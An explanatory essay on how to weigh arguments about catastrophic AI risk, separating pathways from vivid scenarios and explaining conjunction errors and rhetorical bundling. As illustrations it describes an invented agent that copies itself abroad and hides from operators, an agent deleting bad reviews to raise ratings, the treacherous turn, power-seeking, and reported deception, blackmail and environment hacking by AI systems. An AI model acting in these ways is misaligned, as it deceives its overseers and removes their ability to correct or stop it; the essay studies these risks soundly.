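# Separating plausible from implausible scenarios in arguments about catastrophic AI risk

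## What an argument for catastrophic AI risk is made of

An argument for catastrophic AI risk tries to show that artificial intelligence could do harm so large that societies would struggle to survive or reverse it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence for such harms, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and describes the evidence as uneven. Some risks already cause documented harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise".

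An argument for catastrophic AI risk often combines documented facts with uncertain claims. It may start with something nobody disputes, such as criminals using AI for fraud, and end with the death of everyone on Earth. Such an argument is hard to judge as a whole because some of its claims are much more credible than others. Judging them separately requires a few terms and some basic probability.

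### Agents and misalignment

Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an AI agent picks a step, acts, looks at the result and picks another step, often without anyone approving each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain results, and act on its surroundings (for example, by creating files or doing things on the web) with little or no human oversight. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets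 for its own employees.

The Singapore glossary defines alignment as making or modifying an AI so that it meets the behaviour, goals and values that people intend. It adds that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. This is understandable, since testers can observe a system's behaviour but have to infer its goals.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Suppose a shop tells an agent to raise its customer ratings, and the agent finds a way to delete the bad reviews. The ratings go up, but not in the way the shop intended. The agent does not have to be conscious or dislike anyone for this to happen.

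Misalignment is only one way for AI to do damage. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish it from misuse, where a person sets out to do harm and the system may work exactly as designed, and from systemic risk, where harm builds up from interactions among many systems and institutions without any single actor intending it. They also warn that most real cases will mix these causes. Anyone whose argument rests on misalignment therefore has to state and defend that premise. Even a convincing case that developers can solve alignment would not rule out criminals using a well-behaved system to do harm.

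### Scenarios and pathways

In one invented example, a shipping company hands its scheduling to an agent in 2031. The agent scores better when nobody interrupts it, so it copies itself onto rented servers abroad and hides the copies from its operators. By the time an engineer in Rotterdam notices, ports on four continents depend on the agent and nobody dares to switch it off.

That is a scenario: a specific story of how events could lead to a stated outcome. Underneath it lies a pathway, the causal route that the story illustrates:

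- An agent acquires an aim that nobody intended.
- It gains access that nobody meant to give it.
- The people overseeing it fail to notice.
- When they do notice, stopping it costs more than anyone will pay.

Each line is a step, meaning one event or condition with its own evidence and probability. Replacing the shipping company with a hospital chain and Rotterdam with Osaka would produce a new scenario with the same pathway.

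The scenario must be less probable than the pathway, because it requires the whole pathway to happen and also requires it to happen in shipping, in 2031, with an engineer in Rotterdam. A reader who says "that will never happen" is almost certainly right about the scenario but has given little reason to doubt the pathway. Similarly, a writer who describes the engineer vividly has given no evidence for any of the pathway's four steps.

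Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, build their analysis on this distinction. They examine several pathways rather than offer one detailed account of humanity's destruction, and they ask for a separate argument for each step. "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway," they write. For instance, an experiment in which agents pursue unintended aims bears on the first step of the shipping story, but it doesn't show whether overseers would miss the problem or be unable to act on it.

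### Four outcomes that people run together

The outcome is the claimed end state of a pathway. Words like "catastrophe", "collapse" and "the end of the world" cover at least four different outcomes, and evidence that would establish one may be far from enough to establish another.

The mildest is a severe but recoverable catastrophe. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population affected, with the harm spread widely and recovery still possible. Their historical examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. But "affected" is a loose term, and their AI examples include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies and cyberattacks that cripple a country's financial system, so a catastrophe in this sense need not kill many people.

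In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanence is hard to establish, because a collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that it never will. The collapse also has to be worldwide. A guide on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, treats a collapse as existential only if it is both global and irreversible.

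In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with every realistic means of getting it back. People might still be numerous and even rich. This could happen without a disaster if institutions handed over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until nobody could take the decisions back. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change their minds, so delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if that power is lost for good.

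Extinction means that no members of *Homo sapiens* remain, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would fall short of it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an extinction argument has a lot to explain, because people live scattered across the planet, they depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some could adapt after their institutions had gone. Whatever destroyed the institutions would need another way to kill the survivors.

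Writers commonly call the last three existential catastrophes. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a slightly different list in *The precipice* (2020): extinction, unrecoverable collapse and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. A comfortable but powerless humanity would count as disempowered. Whether it would also count as a dystopia depends on how much one thinks self-government matters to a good future, which evidence about AI will not settle.

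People don't always follow these definitions. The post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects cases in which people say "existential risk" and mean extinction. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* covers only extinction scenarios and explicitly treats the two terms as interchangeable. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves accepts extinction as a useful concept but objects that it leaves out other outcomes that analysts fear at least as much. As a result, if someone puts existential risk from AI at 10% and has mostly disempowerment in mind, a listener may well take this to mean a 10% chance that everybody dies.

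### "And", "or" and "if"

How much an unlikely claim weakens an argument depends on how it connects to the argument's other claims.

Some friends plan a picnic for Saturday. One of them, Ravi, owns a large tent, so they will cancel only if it rains *and* Ravi stays at home. There is a 50% chance of rain and, if it rains, a 50% chance that Ravi stays at home. Out of a hundred such Saturdays, it would rain on about 50, and Ravi would stay at home on about 25 of those, so the chance of cancellation is 25%.

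A claim that several things all happen is a conjunction. It is never more probable than its least probable part, and is usually less probable, as it is in this case.

The figure for Ravi is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. It describes how often he stays at home when it rains, which may differ a good deal from how often he stays at home in general. Say he hates driving in the wet and misses only 10% of dry Saturdays. Then he is absent on 25 wet days and 5 dry ones out of a hundred, or 30% overall. Someone who multiplied the 50% for rain by this 30% would get 15%, and would be wrong, because the calculation ignores the fact that rain is what keeps him at home. The correct rule is:

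P(rain and no Ravi) = P(rain) × P(no Ravi, given rain)

Longer chains use the same rule over and over, with each new step conditional on all the earlier ones.

Without the tent, either of two things would cancel the picnic: rain, which has a 50% chance, or the council closing the park, which has a 1% chance. A claim that at least one of several things happens is a disjunction, and it is never less probable than its most probable part, so the chance of cancellation is at least 50%. If closures are independent of the weather, it is 50.5%. If the council closes the park only on wet days, it is 50%, because rain would have cancelled those picnics anyway. If the council closes the park only on dry days, it is 51%.

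Suppose instead that these friends are stubborn, and will cancel the picnic only if it rains *and* the council closes the park. The probabilities of the two events are still 50% and 1%. But the chance of cancellation is now at most 1%, and only 0.5% if the events are unrelated, whereas it was slightly more than 50% when either event was enough.

The same thing happens when someone adds a claim to an argument that already exists. In the version with the tent, cancellation stood at 25%. Add a further condition that has to hold as well, with a 1% chance even when the others are met, and the total drops to a quarter of one percent. Any required step that is less than certain, given the steps before it, lowers the total. An extra *alternative* cannot. A meteorite might hit the park, and mentioning it does not make Saturday's picnic any safer. (It may make the person who mentions it look silly,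 which is a different kind of cost.)

Arguments about AI risk can be conjunctive or disjunctive, and EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models existential risk from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all hold. Nate Soares, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, models the risk as a set of conditions, any one of which could cause a catastrophe. The entry treats both models as simplifications, since a real disaster might follow from two conditions together or from a third alone. Sienicki and Sienicki's account combines both forms. An existential outcome could result from a civilisation-scale catastrophe *and* a failure to survive or recover from it, *or* from a gradual and permanent loss of human influence without such a catastrophe.

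When a claim in an argument is implausible, we should ask whether the conclusion depends on it. Popular stories of AI doom often begin with a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers, but Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophe does not require consciousness. On their account, a system's effects on the world depend on its abilities, what people permit it to do, who is using it and the safeguards around it. If consciousness were required, a sceptic who finds it wildly improbable in machines would have sound reason to dismiss the whole subject. But if they are right, the hostile conscious machine is one scenario among several, and ruling it out does not affect the others.

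Arguments for alarm can fail the same test. Someone might show, with good evidence, that AI-driven failures could bring down banks and power grids across the world, and conclude that humanity might die out. That argument skips a required step, in which something kills the survivors. If that step has a 1% chance once the collapse has happened, extinction by this route is a hundredth as likely as the collapse, and better evidence about banks and power grids will not change that ratio. The collapse might still be a very good reason to worry, but that is a separate concern from extinction.

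When an argument mixes strong and weak claims, an assessor has to find out which claims would make the conclusion substantially less probable if they were false, and how well the evidence supports each of those.

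## How likely and unlikely scenarios come to be argued as one

Bundling means treating claims or scenarios of very different probability as a single thing to accept or reject. People can do this without being dishonest. It takes at least three forms. Someone may build a chain of claims with a weak step among strong ones, list a far-fetched scenario beside ordinary ones, or use the evidence for a modest claim to support a much stronger one.

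### A chain, a list and a swap

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the usual argument that an AI system could escape human control. In outline, it is a chain:

- It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do.
- Whatever its final goal, an AI will probably adopt certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything.
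- An AI that can improve itself may become far more intelligent than people in a short time.
- When people notice a problem and try to correct the AI, it will resist.
- By then it will be able to outwit them, so they will not regain control.

Most people will grant the opening claim, since anyone who has written instructions for somebody else knows how much goes unsaid. The claim that an AI will improve itself so quickly is harder to establish. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei reports that AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, the company he runs, and substantially speeds up work on the next generation of systems. That is evidence of acceleration, but the argument requires a leap so fast that people cannot notice and respond, or some other reason why they would fail to. A reader who has agreed with the opening claims may accept the leap because those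 claims were plausible. Another reader, who finds the leap incredible, may reject the whole argument, including the point about specifying what we want, which would hold however slowly AI improved.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate away all the jobs, and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us. Machine-made propaganda was already a familiar worry, while replacement by nonhuman minds was much further from anything people had seen. These are separate dangers, so doubt about one is no reason to doubt the others, but the letter listed them together and proposed a single remedy, a pause in AI development. That might seem the wrong remedy to someone worried only about propaganda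 and far too mild to someone worried about replacement.

A swap is harder to spot, because the stronger claim can look like a restatement of the weaker one. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner complains that many arguments amount to the claim that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) will be powerful, powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and so it *could* doom us all. One commenter replied with an argument, which they called trivial, that doom is *likely*, at least for readers who already expect superintelligence within a few decades. The commenter argued that nobody knows how to give present-day AI systems any particular set of values, that most of the people building them don't see this as a real problem, and that a superintelligent system will therefore not have values friendly to humans.

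The premise that developers can't choose an AI's values supports only the weaker conclusion that they can't guarantee friendly ones. Similarly, if you can't read Hungarian, you can't be sure of ordering a good wine from a Hungarian menu, but you may well get one, depending on what the restaurant stocks. To conclude that friendly values are unlikely, we would also need to know that training rarely produces them by default. There are arguments for that, but the short version leaves them out, and another commenter protested that it had skipped 99% of the steps.

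### The motte and the bailey

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel gave this kind of manoeuvre its usual name, the motte and bailey. *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005) compares certain doctrines to a medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land behind a ditch, where people want to live but which they cannot hold against a serious attack. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and dank but easy to defend. The inhabitants retreat to the motte when attackers press hard and return to the bailey when the attackers give up.

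Shackel was describing postmodernist writers, but the comparison also fits some arguments about AI. The motte is the claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, which is hard to refute, and the bailey is the claim that AI will probably kill everyone. An advocate might assert the stronger claim in a speech, defend only the weaker one when questioned, and return to the stronger one in the next speech.

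In a later blog post, Shackel corrected the common misunderstanding that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is itself a fallacy. The doctrine is a body of claims, and the fallacy lies in offering arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey. So someone who believes both claims and argues for each separately does not commit the fallacy.

Shackel also thinks we can criticise the adherents of a doctrine when some of them advance the bailey, shielded by others who defend the motte. This criticism needs care when applied to people who worry about AI, because they often have little else in common. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 3% shouldn't have to answer for the views of one who puts it at 95%.

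### Six arguments for one conclusion

Some of the bundling has a historical cause. The AI researcher Richard Ngo went to a conference in 2019 and noticed how much the people there differed in their reasons for thinking AI safety important. He had previously taken these reasons for facets of one idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he set out six, any of which a person could believe without believing the rest:

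- **Maximisers.** A superintelligent AI will act as if it is maximising something. Nobody can write down a goal that captures human values, so it will rapidly seize control and build a future with very little in it that we value.
- **Target loading.** Even if we knew exactly what we wanted, we wouldn't know how to make an AI that tries to do it.
- **Ordinary methods.** AI built without any great breakthrough comes to dominate the economy. Competitors overtake anyone who slows down to align it, and its decisions grow too complex for people to correct.
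- **Human safety.** No person, and perhaps no institution, would stay trustworthy with absolute power over very long periods, so an AI that faithfully carried out somebody's values could still lead us somewhere terrible.
- **Misuse.** People could use obedient AI to invent weapons or to run an unshakeable dictatorship, and hackers could turn it against critical infrastructure.
- **Large impacts.** AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, so it is worth finding out how to steer the change. In a stronger version, humans become the second most intelligent species and lose control of the future for that reason.

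Different evidence would refute each of these arguments. Proof that AI will improve only gradually would seriously weaken the argument about maximisers, as Ngo states it, but wouldn't affect the argument about misuse. The boundaries between the arguments are debatable, as Ngo said at the time, and he later came to see several of the six as parts of one core argument about a species more intelligent than humans.

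Ngo took the abundance of arguments as a mild warning, because members of a field who keep their conclusion while their reasons for it change may be reasoning backwards from what they want to believe. But he also gave an opposing comparison, which he credits to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have worried that somebody would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that a chain reaction would grow much larger than its designers expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. The most extreme version of the chain-reaction worry, that a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, turned out to be wrong. It would still have been a mistake to dismiss the other worries because of it, since the United States deliberately used nuclear weapons in August 1945.

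*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) describes how the field's main argument changed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focused on alignment, assumed that AI would leap ahead suddenly, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. His conclusion relied on the assumption of a sudden leap. One danger in the book, for example, is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once they can't stop it. According to a reader's summary of Adamczewski's piece, this danger requires a sudden leap because, if AI improved gradually, less capable systems would presumably fail to hide their aims first, and people would have a warning.

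Later writers dropped parts of Bostrom's argument. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the concern about alignment without assuming a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and others turned to misuse or to war between great powers. These newer arguments required readers to accept less, but for some time they were less developed. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford, told Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, that many of them had been set out only in a couple of recent blog posts. A reader could therefore combine the detail and confident conclusion of the old argument with the plausibility of the new ones, and believe a case that nobody had made.

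More evidence for the newer arguments has appeared since then. Amodei lists deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking software environments among the behaviours that researchers have seen in AI systems. These findings support any argument that requires AI to misbehave, but they don't establish that any particular version is likely. Someone still has to show that for each version separately.

### "But how?"

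Anyone who argues that AI could defeat humanity will soon be asked how, and reasonably so. Few people are satisfied with "it would find a way", so the writer describes a scenario. The scenario has to include particular companies, machines and mistakes, and the audience starts judging those details.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, included an extinction scenario in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Resources for Part II*, from the book's online supplement, they state that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They accept that each of their choices may look plausible alone while the whole path is very unlikely. If they made ten choices, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 11%. They told a story anyway, partly because stories can be compelling in ways that dry reasoning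 cannot. But a compelling story also makes it easy for readers to forget that it isn't a prediction.

Amodei runs the same risk by listing exotic and less exotic scenarios together. To show how many odd things could go wrong, he suggests that an AI might conclude it was playing a video game whose goal was to defeat all the other players, or might decide to exterminate humanity because humans eat animals. He also suggests the less exotic possibility that training could give an AI an unstable or power-hungry personality. He offers all of these as illustrations, but a hostile reader could quote only the video game example.

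### One number and one label

People often summarise their view of AI risk in a single number, p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at effectively zero.

These two clearly disagree, but we can't tell from the numbers alone what they disagree about. Grey and Segerie point out that people differ over which outcomes count as doom, and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability. Sienicki and Sienicki add that estimates can diverge because people assume different circumstances, such as how much autonomy AI systems will have or how good the safeguards will be.

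Agreement on p(doom) can also mislead. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), scenarios with the same p(doom) differ in economic growth and human welfare. Two people may both say 10%, although one expects enormous prosperity in the remaining 90% of cases and the other expects a world much like today's.

The paper also contains an example of how easily different outcomes are confused. It describes Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of extinction, and sets it beside a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, which in March 2026 gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. But Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

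The label "AI safety" causes similar trouble. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points to Wikipedia's article on the subject, which first defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harms, and then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors and oddities in data that make a system unreliable. A person who thinks robot takeovers are nonsense could therefore reject "AI safety" and unintentionally reject work on making medical software cope with a blurry scan. (The review left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. It shows that the label is broad, but it can't tell us what share of the field worries about extinction.)

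### Amodei's charge and the replies to it

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accuses pessimists of something close to bundling. By his account, they argue that an AI trained on a great variety of tasks will learn to seek power in general, because gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and will take power from humanity once it is capable enough. Amodei objects that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that the argument rests on many unstated assumptions, some of them weak.

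He singles out the assumption that an AI will pursue one narrow goal in a clean, calculating way. Anthropic's researchers, he writes, have found AI models to be much more psychologically complex than that. The models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, and later training seems to select among these motivations more than it installs a new goal.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that writers describe an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain, and that an AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave the same way. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal that doesn't directly conflict with having it, and that even an AI guided by virtues or rules could conclude that it ought to have more power. He also quotes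 Harlan Stewart, who complains that Amodei never identifies the critics he is answering, and that he demands they prove the danger when developers should have to show that their project is safe.

The reply succeeds on the number of goals, because the lone paperclip goal is a teaching device and the argument doesn't depend on it. But Amodei also doubts that an AI will pursue its goals so cleanly. Mowshowitz answers that a sufficiently advanced AI should "get over it" and act more or less optimally, much as he thinks people do when they become very good at something. This is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, and it needs its own evidence. The short version of the argument therefore leaves out at least one debatable step, though pessimists have defended that step at length elsewhere.

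Stewart's complaint about unnamed critics is also partly justified. Amodei says that "many" people believe catastrophe is inevitable. Because he doesn't name them, readers can't check who holds that belief, and may assume that everyone more worried than Amodei holds it.

### Predicting the outcome without the route

There is a good argument against separating scenarios at all, and Amodei himself gives a version of it. He argues that AI models develop many strange behaviours, that some fraction of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some fraction of those will be destructive. "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens," he writes. If many different failures could end in disaster, showing that each one is improbable does little to show that disaster is unlikely.

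Yudkowsky and Soares go further and distinguish hard calls about the future from easy ones, in a passage that Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, counts among the best in their book. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will have melted ten minutes after it lands in a glass of hot water, even though no one can predict where each of its molecules will be. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. You can easily predict that Stockfish will beat you, but you would have to play as well as it does to predict its moves.

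This reasoning is legitimate, and it is a good answer to anyone who objects only to the details of a story, as the engineer in Rotterdam does.

The examples work, however, because we have independent reasons to expect the same outcome however events unfold. We know from physics that ice melts in hot water. We know that Stockfish's programmers built it to win, that its opponent wants it to lose, and what counts as winning. A similar argument about AI would need good reasons to believe that a future system will steer towards some outcome, that it will be able to overcome human resistance, and that people could not survive that outcome. The last of these is needed because even a system that always got its way might leave humanity powerless but alive.

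These beliefs are shared conditions that several pathways depend on. Refuting one scenario does little to weaken the case if the beliefs are well supported, and describing fifty scenarios doesn't strengthen it if they aren't, because the same doubt applies to all fifty. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, therefore makes a more useful kind of objection than a critic who disputes the details of a single scenario.

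How strong the defence must be also depends on the conclusion it supports. Amodei argues that misalignment is a real risk but explicitly denies that first principles make it probable, so a few credible ingredients may be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone dies, so they need the shared conditions to be close to certain.

### Reassuring arguments bundle too

Amodei also describes the opposite extreme, the view that AI can't turn on people. Its holders reason that companies train AI to do what humans ask, so a dangerous impulse would have nowhere to come from, just as nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner going on a murderous rampage. This argument treats companies' efforts to train AI to follow instructions as if they always succeeded, and Amodei cites plenty of cases in which they failed.

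Another reassuring mistake is to conclude that a claim is false because an argument for it fails. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and criticises them for offering thought experiments and unexamined premises where they needed extraordinary evidence. Even if that criticism is entirely fair, it shows only that two authors did not prove their case, while the headline confidently predicts that the catastrophe will not happen.

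Some critics argue against one scenario and dismiss the others with it. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it very unlikely that AI would get out of control and destroy humanity, because she doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. She added that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from things that matter now. But her reason applies only to an AI that acts on its own aims. Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse, such as a small group using AI to help make a deadly pathogen, as a separate pathway. Misuse requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with bad values, so Mitchell's argument does not rule it out.

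Zoellner similarly ignores long lists of claims completely, reasoning that anyone can produce a hundred arguments for anything and that a longer argument has more places to go wrong. One commenter replied that the extra details in a long argument often explain it or narrow it down, and that the conclusion can still be true if they are false. Another agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but thought the same of the arguments for survival. Zoellner estimated the probability of doom at 2–20%, which the post calls "very low". Several commenters thought even this was high enough to make AI an urgent concern.

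There is also some evidence that experts who hold one reassuring belief about AI tend to hold others. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in AI and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and gave more weight to catastrophic risk. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the clusters may look different in the wider profession.

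Beliefs about AI can be correlated for good reason. For example, someone who believes that an AI has no goals can reasonably doubt that it would resist being turned off, because it would have no reason of its own to. But the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks in general needs further support, because people could still use an AI without goals to cause harm.

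## What bundling does to probability estimates

Anyone who hears a bundled argument has to estimate how probable all its claims are together. In decades of experiments, psychologists have found that people overestimate the probability of some combinations of events and underestimate that of others. These experiments used everyday matters such as illnesses, television ratings and lottery tickets, and none tested AI scenarios, so applying the results to AI is an inference.

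### Detail that makes a story feel likelier

In the best-known experiment, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), 142 students read about an invented woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then had to say which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

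This mistake, judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how well each description resembled Linda, and mentioning feminism improves the resemblance. When they left out the sketch of her personality and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To check, Tversky and Kahneman had another 119 students rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read it that way. 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating.

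Experts make the same kind of mistake about the future. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the group given the more demanding prediction rated it more than three times as probable. Students made a similar mistake about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. They estimated a 2.2% probability for such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

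Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a scenario includes a cause, people tend to think about a conditional probability. They can easily imagine how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* Russia invaded Poland. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for both events together, although the invasion itself may be very unlikely.

The forecasters can be partly defended. Those who got the bare question may not have thought of Poland at all, in which case the scenario gave the other group useful information and 0.14% was too low. The two answers still conflict, since anyone who gives 0.47% to an invasion and a suspension must give at least 0.47% to a suspension. But the experiment doesn't show which figure was worse. A scenario can legitimately raise someone's estimate of an outcome by including a route they had missed.

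Adding a motive to a scenario makes it seem more likely, just as adding a cause does. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and asked students to rank possible findings of a police investigation into him by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, even though that option excludes killings for any other reason.

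Scenarios about AI tend to be full of causes and motives. The shipping agent copies itself abroad because it scores better when nobody interrupts it, and each event in the story leads to the next. If people judge such stories as they judged the importer, they will find the whole chain more believable than they should. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios leads people to overrate a plan's chance of success, because they can picture success as a series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many unlikely ways. People could therefore overrate a detailed account of how companies and governments will keep AI under control as much as one of how they will lose control.

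### Lists that seem less likely than their best item

A disjunction, "A or B", can't be less probable than A alone, but people often judge it to be. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, gave 174 students three sets of four statements to rank by probability: A, B, "A or B", and "not A or not B". The events included a peace treaty between Syria and Israel and a top-ten rating for Bill Cosby's television show. The students then classified each single event as likely or unlikely.

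Over 80% of the time, the students ranked "A or B" below at least one of its parts. When one event seemed likely and the other unlikely, 52%, 78% and 66% of students in the three sets ranked "A or B" below exactly one part. Most of the others ranked it below both parts, which is a larger error.

In ordinary speech, "or" can mean "one or the other but not both". "A or B but not both" can be less probable than A, so students who read "or" that way may not have made an error. Carlson and Yates therefore gave some students the wording "A or B, or both", but it made no detectable difference.

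Their explanation is that people average. Suppose each event has a score in someone's mind, positive if it seems likely and negative if it seems unlikely. The score for the disjunction is then a weighted average:

score(A or B) = w × score(A) + (1 − w) × score(B)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. Say A has a score of +6 and B has a score of −4. With equal weights, "A or B" gets ½ × 6 + ½ × (−4) = +1. Even someone who pays far more attention to A, with a weight of 0.8, arrives at 4.8 − 0.8 = +4. The correct score can't be lower than +6, since A alone is enough to make the disjunction true. (These scores only put events in order. They are not probabilities.)

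Carlson and Yates use a different rule for "A and B", in which people add the two scores. The same events then get 6 − 4 = +2. That is lower than the score for A, as it should be, but well above the −4 for B, even though "A and B" can never be more probable than B. A chain of events with one unlikely step would therefore seem more probable than that step.

This arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The conjunction was chosen by 58% of them. When the question instead combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% chose the conjunction, although the separate probabilities were the same. So the connection between the events matters too. Carlson and Yates accept that no known model fits all the data, and report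 that several earlier researchers had found few disjunction errors. Their students also ranked events instead of giving percentages, so the results show that people underrate disjunctions but not by how much.

If people average the dangers of AI in this way, a list will suffer from its far-fetched entries. A reader of the 2023 open letter who thinks machine-made propaganda nearly certain and replacement by nonhuman minds absurd should think it nearly certain that at least one of them will happen, but might come away with something closer to "maybe". (Weak arguments can also make strong ones less persuasive, which is a separate effect.)

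### Naming the possibilities

So far the extra claims have changed the event that people were judging. But an estimate can also change when the event stays the same and only its description gets longer. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is its share of the total:

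P(H rather than A) = support(H) / [support(H) + support(A)]

Suppose a commuter has 2 units of support for "the train will be late" and 6 for "the train will be on time". The judged probability of a late train is 2/8, or 25%. Somebody then asks whether the train will be late because of a signal failure, a missing driver or any other cause. The event is the same, but the examples bring reasons for lateness to mind. If support for lateness rises to 4, the probability rises to 4/10, or 40%. Psychologists call listing specific causes like this *unpacking* the hypothesis. Unpacking the alternative, by listing reasons why the train might be on time, lowers the estimate.

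Doctors can judge a set of possibilities more likely when some of them are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors and told them that she had only one condition. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis and two other diseases. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69% on average. Naming the three diseases raised the total for the same set of possibilities by 19 percentage points and lowered the estimate for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

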